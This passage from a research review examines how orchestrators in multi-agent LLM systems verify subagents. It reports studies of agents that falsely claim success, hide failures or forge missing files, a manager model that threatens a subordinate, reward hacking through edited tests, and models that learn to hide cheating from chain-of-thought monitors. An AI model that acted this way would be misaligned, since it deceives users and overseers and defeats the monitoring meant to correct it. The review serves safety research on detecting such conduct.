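Larger datasets have problems too. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, created by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This makes it clear which step caused each failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the dataset contains surface cues to the right answer, so a model can score well without comparing the steps.

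### How early a failure shows

If a run that is going to fail looks different early on, the orchestrator can stop it before it wastes more time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing automatic detectors the first quarter, half or three quarters of a run. They measured how often a detector gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

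On SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks, a detector that used the links between steps reached about 74 percent after the first quarter of a run. Failed runs in this collection are shorter than successful ones, and a detector that used only the size of the run did better, at 79 percent. On tau-bench, which tests agents on tasks such as customer service, no detector reached 70 percent even when given the complete run.

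The experiment also gave the detectors information that a live system wouldn't have, because nobody knows when a run is a quarter finished until it ends. The detectors mostly used the structure of a run, so a language model that reads the content might notice more. For example, A's second error page is an obvious warning to anyone who reads it, but by structure alone it is just another tool response.

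### Asking narrower questions

A verifier may do better with specific questions than with a request to find whatever went wrong. For *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 20 research tasks. A judge, GPT-4.1, read the complete trajectory and gave the same answers as human annotators on 94 to 99 percent of the questions, depending on the agent and the set of tasks.

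One task asks how many points drivers over 28 scored at the Formula 1 race that followed a famous radio message by Kimi Räikkönen. The checklist has twelve questions, including whether the agent looked up the season's calendar and whether it named the right drivers. Three agents tried the task:

- GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure almost perfectly and scored 97 out of 100 for compliance, but it picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong answer.
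- GPT-4.1 got the right answer and scored 84. It lost points for adding up the total itself when the procedure called for a code tool.
- o3-mini scored 25 and got the wrong answer. It never checked the calendar and assumed the wrong race came next.

A high compliance score is therefore weak evidence of a correct result. On the 15 tasks taken from GAIA, GPT-4.1-mini scored much higher on compliance than o3-mini (70.2 against 44.3 points) but answered five tasks correctly, one fewer than o3-mini. GPT-4.1's mental arithmetic was acceptable if the orchestrator needs only the number, but it was a fault if a company's procedures require a calculator.

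The high agreement with humans also depends on a good checklist. Some of the questions contain the correct intermediate result, such as the name of the next race, because the researchers had already solved the task. An orchestrator usually can't write such questions. But it could ask whether A downloaded the table from the regulator, because it can write that question before the run begins and check the answer in the log.

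### Mistakes that pass the final check

Outcome checks fail too, and often because the check is too shallow. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three types involve verification and make up 23.5 percent of the failures:

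- The team stopped before the work was finished (6.2 percent).
- Nobody checked the result, or only part of it (8.2 percent).
- Someone checked the result and wrongly approved it (9.1 percent).

Adding a verifier could fix the second problem but not the third, which was slightly more common. Cemri and colleagues found that many final checks were superficial, such as confirming that a program compiles, when a chess program can compile and still allow illegal moves. Task success improved by 15.6 percent when they added a check of the work against the original objective. This supports improving an orchestrator's outcome tests before having it read trajectories.

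Agents also often approve a mistake in runs that still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With Kimi K2 the figures were 83 and 43 percent, and with GPT-OSS-120B they were 94 and 50 percent. The higher rates in failed runs don't show that bad checking caused the failures, because any run that ends with an approved wrong answer counts as both a failure and a case of bad checking.

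Sometimes no agent in the chain treats checking as its job. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. B and C made the same mistake with A's file. A single model can have a related problem. In benchmark tests described in *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 tended to finish a plausible artifact before verifying exact identifiers and strict requirements. A quick look at the finished work is likely to miss those details.

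An orchestrator also has to act on the faults it notices. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes "detection without consequence" in its list of failures between agents. An orchestrator might read in A's report that the figures come from a newspaper, point this out, and use the file anyway. A study that counts only whether a verifier mentions the problem would record this as a success, even though the user still gets the wrong numbers.

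### Is it the coordinator or the checking?

People who argue for a central orchestrator often cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently but only 4.4-fold when an orchestrator coordinates them. The paper compares four kinds of team with a single agent in 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, all with about the same token budget.

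| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, plus messages between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the records of the runs, rather than counting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that the share of tasks the teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share a single agent failed. Once they accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, figures like 17.2 and 4.4 did not significantly predict success.

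Besides checking, the orchestrator divided the task, followed progress over several rounds, compared the subagents' outputs and combined them. The independent arrangement did none of this, and its software simply joined the outputs together. Nobody tested an orchestrator that did everything except check, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 comes from checking.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of merely having an orchestrator. Suppose n agents work on separate parts, each part goes wrong with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then at most n × p. If an orchestrator detects and corrects a share d of the errors, this limit falls to n × p × (1 − d). An orchestrator with d = 0 might still divide the work better, but it doesn't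 stop any errors.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 don't give a usable estimate of d, the share of mistakes an orchestrator catches. If checking explained the whole difference between them, d would be about 74 percent (1 − 4.4/17.2). But in this model, a team of four can fail at most four times as often as one agent, and the main comparison used teams of up to four, so the 17.2 must measure something other than the failures in the model.

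The orchestrator reduced some types of error more than others. Omissions, where an agent left out something already established, fell from 24.1 percent with independent agents to 8.3 percent with an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 percent, and accumulated numerical errors only from 23.2 to 18.3 percent. Kim and colleagues credit the large drop in omissions to the orchestrator's work of combining results, and the smaller drop in numerical errors to checking the parts.

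The results on individual tasks also suggest that dividing the work can matter more than checking it. On financial analysis, independent agents solved 57 percent more tasks than a single agent, even though nobody compared their outputs. Adding an orchestrator raised the gain to 81 percent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, independent agents did 70 percent worse than a single agent. A team with an orchestrator still did 50 percent worse, so checking didn't make up for the harm done by splitting the task.

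Venkataramani and colleagues isolate the effect of checking much better, because they added a verifier without reorganising the team. They found changes of a few points in most settings, some of them negative. Changes of that size are a more realistic expectation than a fourfold reduction in errors for an orchestrator that already coordinates its subagents and is only adding checks.

### Correct work that fails the test

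Outcome tests also reject good work. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, an agent writes a fix and a test suite checks whether it works. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI's audit had found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data, so a pass didn't necessarily show that a model could solve a new problem.

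Tests like these can be too narrow because someone wrote them with one particular fix in mind. They may require a function name or error message that isn't in the problem description, so a subagent that fixes the bug another way fails. An outcome test can therefore unnecessarily restrict how a subagent solves a problem, just as a required sequence of tool calls can.

Suppose a subagent fixes 80 of 100 bugs correctly, and faulty tests reject 10 of those 80 fixes. Even if the tests also reject all 20 bad fixes, a third of the 30 rejected fixes are correct. Running the subagent again won't help much, because the same test will probably reject the next correct fix too. The orchestrator needs a way to check the test itself, such as having a reviewer compare the test's requirement with the original request.

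Adding verifiers can increase the share of sound work that gets rejected. If three verifiers each wrongly reject 10 percent of sound work, their errors are independent, and all three must approve, they will reject about 27 percent of it (1 − 0.9³). But if each misses 30 percent of faults, the three together will miss only 2.7 percent (0.3³).

*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a real system that searches for proofs of open problems. The system required its verifiers to agree unanimously and "failed closed", meaning that it counted an error in the checking process as a rejection. One malfunctioning verifier could therefore block any proof. The system also kept its verifiers' criticism in memory, so a mistaken rejection could mislead the agents in later attempts.

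## Whether deception shows in the result or only in the steps

Most of the mistakes in those experiments were honest ones. But a subagent can also report success when its trajectory shows that it failed, which researchers call upward deception. Subagent A did this in the market brief when it said it had saved a table but didn't mention that the download had failed. A verifier can catch some false reports by opening the artifact, but others can be detected only from the log.

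### Claiming more success than the record supports

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define upward deception by comparing two judgments of the same run. Let g be the user's goal, R the agent's final report and τ its trajectory. A function Φ returns 1 if the evidence it receives shows success and 0 if it shows failure. The agent has deceived its superior when

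Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Because Φ is always 0 or 1, this happens only when the report looks like a success and the trajectory shows a failure. The definition does not depend on intent, so an agent that lost track of an error page counts the same as one that deliberately hid it.

Guo's team measured how often this happens by giving agents 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. The prompts didn't encourage lying, and the agents could always have said what went wrong. All 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

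| What went wrong | What counted as deception | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Not reporting the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file lacked the information needed | Answering without saying so | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file wouldn't open, but one with a similar name did | Using the other file without saying so | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
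| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | Not reporting the failure | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The document didn't exist | Not reporting the failure | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

In the last group of tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus did so in 70 percent of its runs. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but labelled them as synthetic, and Guo and colleagues counted any hint that a file was synthetic as honest.

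Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek, from 95.0 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2, and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. Orchestrators often ask subagents for fixed formats, as this one did when it gave A the column names. Adding a field for reporting problems might help, though the researchers didn't test one.

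Second, they told the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual. Deception fell from 63.8 to 25.0 percent in one model, from 83.3 to 50.0 in another, and from 77.5 to 30.0 in the third. These reductions are large for a change that adds a sentence or two to the prompt, though the paper calls them limited.

The agent in these tasks reports to a user, not an orchestrator. An orchestrator's instructions to a subagent look much like a user's, so similar behaviour seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show it. The judge model could spot deception from only the task, the document and the agent's answer because the researchers had broken the tools themselves and knew that any confident answer had no basis. An orchestrator would first have to find out that the tool had failed.

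### Newer models and lies by omission

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them released in the second half of 2026, on simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. Each of the 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure. The agent may read a message claiming that company policy forbids part of the job, receive a notice threatening its future use, or find a corrupt file. A judge model then reads the whole trajectory and compares what the agent told the user with what it had seen and done by that point.

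The deception rate was zero for Claude Opus 5, 1.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 2.2 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The highest rates were 15.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates exclude runs on which the judge reached no clear verdict, about 15 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra.

The judge sorted the deceptive runs into three types:

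- Falsification: the agent states something that the record contradicts.
- Concealment: the agent leaves out an important fact that it knew, in a report that seems complete.
- Equivocation: the agent uses evasive wording about a problem it had noticed.

Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify across all nine models, 343 involved falsification, 69 concealment and two equivocation. About one in six was therefore a lie by omission, like A's report. The true share may be higher, because to spot an omission the judge has to notice that the agent left out something it had learned many turns earlier.

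A model that rarely deceives on one test may deceive often on another. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) compared neutral tasks with versions of the same tasks that gave the agent a reason or an opportunity to deceive. Claude Opus 5, which had no deceptive runs in AgentDecept, deceived in 9.3 percent of the neutral tool-use tasks and 36.0 percent of the altered ones. On long jobs where the facts changed partway through, its rates were 58.3 and 83.3 percent respectively. People agreed with the judge in 97 of 100 sampled cases, and most of the disagreements concerned omissions. The two benchmarks use different tasks, rules and judges, so an orchestrator can't rely on either figure for its own work.

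Deception can be common even in coding tasks, where a program can test the result. With an inducement, the nine models deceived in an average of 37 percent of coding tasks, 51 percent of tool-use tasks and 87 percent of long jobs. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding than in tool use, at about 64 to 68 percent against 36 percent. Deception in the coding tasks includes exploiting the tests, so a passing test may be part of the false report.

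### What each inspection would reveal

A's final report is literally true. Testing A's file would reveal the old numbers, but not whether A had hidden anything or made an innocent mistake. The tool log shows that A saw two failures and left them out of the report, and A's chain of thought shows that it knew the newspaper's figures were a substitute.

The log matters more if the newspaper's figures happen to be current. The user would then get a correct brief and no test of the file would find a fault, but the orchestrator would go on trusting a subagent that swaps sources without saying so.

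Four runs that Zhang and colleagues describe show how much depends on the kind of lie:

| Task | What the agent reported | What the artifact shows | What the log adds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Clean up a mailbox | It had deleted all the eligible threads | The threads are still there | The agent used up its search quota and deleted nothing |
| Update a playlist | It had added the requested songs | The songs to remove are still there | The agent stopped after a notice threatened its future use |
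| Forward a return label | It had sent the printable label | An attachment with the right filename | The label was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own |
| Send a resignation letter | Nothing about any change | A letter with text in it | The original file was empty, so the agent wrote the contents |

An orchestrator could expose the first two by opening the mailbox and the playlist. The last two are harder to expose because the agent forged what an outcome check would inspect. Both would pass a check that an attachment exists. The run with the forged label received a higher task-completion score than a run in which another agent admitted it couldn't forward the label. To catch a forgery, the verifier has to compare the document with the original or read the log.

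Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, built separate checks for false claims and unearned answers, then applied both to five agent setups on 108 professional tasks. To test a claim of success, their software reruns the task's grading program on the saved output and treats the claim as false if the grader confirms that the work failed. This is an outcome check, and it found false claims even among runs recorded as passes.

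For answers that pass, the software uses the trajectory to trace where each value came from. A value may appear in a command's output, in a file the agent read, in text the agent typed itself, or nowhere at all. All five setups had some passing runs in which the agent had done no traceable computation. An outcome check can't find these runs because their answers are right. But if an agent invents a number and then has a script print it, the trace makes the number look computed. A's newspaper figures would probably pass the trace too, because they come from a page A read, even though it wasn't the regulator's.

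Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes cleared all of the team's checks. Runs also failed if the grader gave a different result the second time or the agent's score changed when it repeated the task, so that figure doesn't measure dishonesty.

Rerunning the test works much better than asking a model to judge whether a report sounds honest. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and colleagues on agents that falsely claim success. In that work, confident language swayed the model judges, and even the best setup ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

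### Which steps give the most away

A verifier that checks the steps can read the actions, the chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that compare these options. One group changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and tests whether the verifier can detect that the change affected the answer. Another uses problems with only a few possible solutions and tests whether the verifier can identify which one the model used. The rest measure whether it can detect a property of the result, such as cheating on a programming test.

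The score multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. In terms of misses and false alarms, that is

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A verifier that misses 30 percent of deceptive runs and flags 10 percent of honest ones scores 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. One that flags every run scores zero, because it flags all the honest runs too.

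OpenAI gave the verifier the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer, or all of the model's messages. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading the actions and final answer. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to check. Giving the verifier more time to think helped more when it had access to the chain of thought.

These results suggest that a verifier that already reads A's tool calls would learn more by also reading A's reasoning, provided that training hasn't taught the model to omit such remarks. They don't show that step checks beat outcome checks, because OpenAI compared parts of the trajectory with each other and had no view limited to the final report or the artifact. The view with actions includes the tool calls, so it is a step check too.

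OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". The questions helped most when the verifier could read the model's reasoning as it answered. They helped less when the verifier saw only the answers, which OpenAI takes as a sign that models are not forthcoming in them. An orchestrator that resumes A to ask about its numbers, but sees only another final message, should therefore expect to learn less.

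The tests have weaknesses. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released many of them in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and corrected a problem with the hint tests. Those tests run the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. The original method kept any problem where the hint seemed to make a difference, but many of those differences were due to chance. The new method uses 60 percent of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. After the correction, an apparent fall in monitorability on one test turned out to be noise.

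Researchers who later ran the released tests found that stricter selection can leave very few problems to score. With three small DeepSeek models, only 3 to 5 percent of the problems in one set of 500 remained on average. The remaining problems differ from model to model, so two models' scores may be based on different questions.

They found a more basic problem in a programming test that asks for something supposedly impossible and counts any run that passes as cheating. The test sets a length limit far below the length of a reference solution. In one case, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. The test counts that solution as cheating, so a verifier that correctly judged it honest would lose points. On the tests with a length limit, the verifier's result rose by about 17 percentage points when the researchers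 counted only runs in which the model had cheated without a good reason.

The critics also argue that hint tests and tests of solution methods mainly show how openly a model explains itself. Only the third group of tests, which includes the programming test, measures whether a verifier can detect misconduct. This criticism appeared after Guan and colleagues had published their correction, and it doesn't address the supposedly impossible limits.

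### Comparing reports with each other

An orchestrator can sometimes detect a lying subagent without seeing any subagent's steps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. The agent isn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

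Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies: averaging all the scouts' reports, and ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the bad scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Newer models generally did better, so an orchestrator's ability to catch lying scouts this way depends on its model.

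In the market brief, the orchestrator could ask two more subagents to look up a few operators' subscriber numbers in the companies' annual reports. If both disagreed with A's file, the error would probably be A's. If the orchestrator asked only one more subagent and it disagreed with A, the orchestrator would know that one of the two was wrong, but not which.

This method requires the orchestrator to assign overlapping work. It also relies on subagents failing in different ways, whereas the experiment had a single scripted liar. Anthropic reports that agents built on the same model tend to act alike. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Three copies of A might therefore confirm each other's stale figures. The method may also miss omissions, because a report that leaves something out need not contradict another report.

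An orchestrator that learns to distrust the odd one out can also reject the only correct report. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one subagent finds that the regulator has corrected its table and two others rely on the old version, the majority is wrong. Contradictory reports are therefore a good reason to check the sources or the logs before rejecting the minority view.

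### Signals inside the model

A verifier may be able to detect a coming lie before the agent has written anything false. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 runs of Qwen3-14B on tasks like those in the upward deception experiment, half of them honest and half deceptive. They recorded the model's internal activity up to the last step before its behaviour revealed whether the run was honest or deceptive. They then trained a detector on 1,500 of these runs and tested it on the other 500.

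The detector gave a deceptive run a higher score than an honest one about 89 percent of the time. A version that excluded the last seven steps before the giveaway did just as well, at 90 percent. After the first step of a run, the detectors were right an average of 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, but after ten steps they were right 80 percent of the time. Both groups of runs faced the same kinds of broken tools and missing files, so the detector wasn't just responding to the task going wrong.

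The researchers also tried to change the outcome of flagged runs by adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction typical of honest runs. The detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs, and 121 of those became honest. It also flagged 48 of the 250 honest runs, and the adjustment made 13 of those deceptive.

Those counts give a miss rate of about 14 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 19 percent. Half of the test runs were deceptive; if only one in ten were, with the same error rates, about two thirds of the flagged runs would be honest. An orchestrator could reasonably use the warning to decide which logs to read, but it shouldn't reject work because of the warning alone. The evidence comes from a single model family, and the method requires access to the agent's internal activity.

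Zhang and colleagues avoided that last requirement. They had an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read the transcripts of Gemini models, and used a probe to look for signs of deception in the open model's internal activity. When the deception involved falsification, the probe ranked deceptive runs above honest ones about 98 percent of the time. This method still checks steps, because the open model needs the transcript.

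Despite its high ranking score, the probe raises many false alarms when it is set to catch every falsification. With the alarm set to go off in 1 percent of ordinary turns, it caught only 19 percent of the runs with falsification. At 2 percent it caught 57 percent, and at 5 percent it caught all 37. A typical run in the benchmark has 16 turns. If false alarms are independent and any alarm sends a run for review, a 1 percent rate per turn would send about 15 percent of honest runs for review (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and a 5 percent rate would send 56 percent.

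### When the manager misreports

The orchestrator also reports to someone, and a user who reads only its summary is in much the same position as an orchestrator that reads only subagent A's summary. In Manager Coercion Bench, a 2026 test of how AI models treat subordinates, a model needs a simple office task done, such as tidying a data file. Only another agent, Atlas, can do it, and Atlas politely refuses. The model can ask again, report that the task is complete or, in some versions of the test, report that it failed.

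When the test offered no way to report failure, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. The other four models never did under the same conditions, which shows that this tendency can be specific to the model. When the test included an option to report failure, Grok made no false claims and Gemini made one. This supports giving every agent in the hierarchy an easy way to report that a job failed, as the fixed-format result does for subagents.

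A user could have exposed these claims by asking for the file, since Atlas never produced one. An orchestrator's summary is harder to check when the work exists but the orchestrator misdescribes it. For example, the orchestrator might present A's figures as official data even though A had said they came from a newspaper. The user would have to compare the summary with A's report to find the error.

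Many of the managers also threatened Atlas. In the version with an option to report failure, the four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's standing or existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Adding an instruction not to coerce Atlas eliminated the most serious threats. Such threats may make subagents less honest. In AgentDecept, the agent that stopped halfway through the playlist and kept quiet about it did so after a threat to its future use.

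*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agent 1 knows what several targets are worth and reports their values to Agent 2, which chooses a target based only on those reports. Agent 1 then chooses from what remains. Agent 1 lied about the values in 72 of 128 reports, and in every repetition of the experiment at least 37.5 percent of its reports were false. Agent 2 often chose a target whose value Agent 1 had overstated, leaving the valuable ones for Agent 1.

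The setup rewards Agent 1 for misleading its partner, so the rate is weak evidence about an orchestrator with nothing to gain from lying. But Agent 1 also passes both agents' choices on to the agent that runs the game, so those choices can look normal even when one was based on a lie. A verifier could catch the lie by comparing the values Agent 1 received with the values it passed on, which requires the messages between the agents but not their reasoning.

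## How checking changes what subagents do

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents had no chance to adapt to the check being tested. Agents can adapt through training, which can change the model so that the next version of subagent A behaves differently on every job. They can also adapt within a run, even though the model stays the same, because A may act on what it reads about the check or copy what another subagent got away with.

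### Learning what the scorer wants

Training on results strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score, so a weak test of subscribers.csv could teach A to fill the columns from a newspaper. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely do similar things, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or downplaying problems.

A model can pick up such a trick without knowing that anything is scoring it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and then does it. The boat that spun in circles in a well-known video-game experiment was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeker may see that it could fake a test result, decide that the grader would probably notice, and do the job properly.

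A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so we can't tell them apart by observing them in normal use. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise in order to finish. The more the copies' behaviour differs, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

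The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The team also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the preferences were about style, such as which quotation marks to use. There too, later versions sided with the grader over users or developers more often, while choices between two authorities that weren't graders changed much less. This difference makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing whatever the documents told them.

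The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had read any of the documents, so believing in a grader that values honesty lowered the rate, while the opposite belief left it roughly unchanged. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, but it is some evidence that training on results doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Training that specifically teaches cheating does seem to make models more reward-seeking. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

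Their definition of a grader includes a monitor in a working system. If A is a reward-seeker and the orchestrator announces that it will check the column names, A learns how little work is enough. Good behavior in tests where A expects someone to read its log is also weak evidence of what A will do when it expects a glance at the file.

### Why such habits spread

Several groups have started using mathematics from the study of natural selection to describe how habits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A habit of working out what the grader wants can help on every test, even though a trick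 for passing one test may not work on the next.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for the kind of training DeepSeek used, in which each attempt's score depends on how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. In each batch, the push towards a behaviour is

push = k × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage (how far they score above the group's average, in standard deviations), and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

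Suppose 10 percent of A's attempts swap in a convenient source without saying so. These attempts pass the test 80 percent of the time, and the others pass 40 percent of the time. The average score is then 0.44, the standard deviation is about 0.50, and the advantage of attempts that swap sources is about 0.73, so the push is 0.073k. If only 1 percent of attempts swapped sources, the push would be about 0.008k, roughly a ninth as strong. A bad habit therefore grows slowly while it is rare, but a developer who reads a sample of transcripts is also least likely to find it then.

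Training can reinforce a habit that accompanies high scores without causing them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it couldn't spread if no attempt showed it. Checking only outcomes, without reading A's final report, could therefore still shape how A writes its reports. If the runs that pass usually end with a short, confident message, training will favour such messages, even on jobs where A should have mentioned a problem.

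### Penalising the reasoning

If results are easy to game, a developer might prefer to train on the steps. The chain of thought is often the most revealing part of the steps, so the developer could penalise remarks in it, such as A's comment that the newspaper's figures were close enough.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an agent that had to repair software until its tests passed and could cheat by changing the tests. One version of the agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. The other also had to avoid setting off a monitor, a second model that read the agent's chain of thought for signs of cheating. The monitored version produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor had caught nearly all of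 the first version's cheating but caught almost none of the second's, because the second had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it cheated.

The penalty stopped some of the cheating, but it also removed nearly all the evidence of the cheating that continued. The researchers could see this only because their tasks included a separate program that detected whether the agent had changed the tests. Without such a program, a developer would see the alarms stop and conclude that the problem was solved.

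The monitor in that experiment read only the agent's reasoning. The cheats were crude, so a verifier that also read the agent's actions could have seen the agent edit the tests. More complicated cheating may be harder to do without reasoning about it openly, though Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to lessen as models improve.

In another test, the monitor was used only to reject finished attempts. Halfway through training, the agent that had never faced the penalty often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Those attempts use a lot of compute, but the rejections at least show an orchestrator that it has nothing it should use. The agent trained against the monitor could always get an attempt accepted.

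Later work is more reassuring, since it indicates that a present-day subagent would probably struggle to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase letters. The frontier models followed them between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow an instruction, but still didn't correct themselves. Larger models had somewhat better control, while longer reasoning and further training made it worse. Telling a model that it was being monitored improved its score only slightly.

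Baker's agent didn't need that skill, though, because training had shaped its reasoning directly. OpenAI accepts that such training pressure could still make reasoning less useful for monitoring, and repeats its commitment not to apply any directly to its frontier models' reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not prevent concealment either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which penalizing only a model's final actions also led it to conceal its reward hacking, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. Baker and colleagues had warned of something like this. The same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that targets one can affect the other.

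### Approving a step before its result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different way to train on steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for what it makes possible later, so an agent can learn a plan in which an innocent-looking first step sets up a cheat in the second. Under MONA, each step counts only for itself:

ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

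MONA: reward now + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer can forecast as far ahead as it likes, but it does so without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step seems sensible to the overseer in advance. The Google DeepMind team proves that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise a cheat, because the agent gains nothing now from setting up a cheat that only raises later rewards.

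In one experiment, a small Gemini model reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

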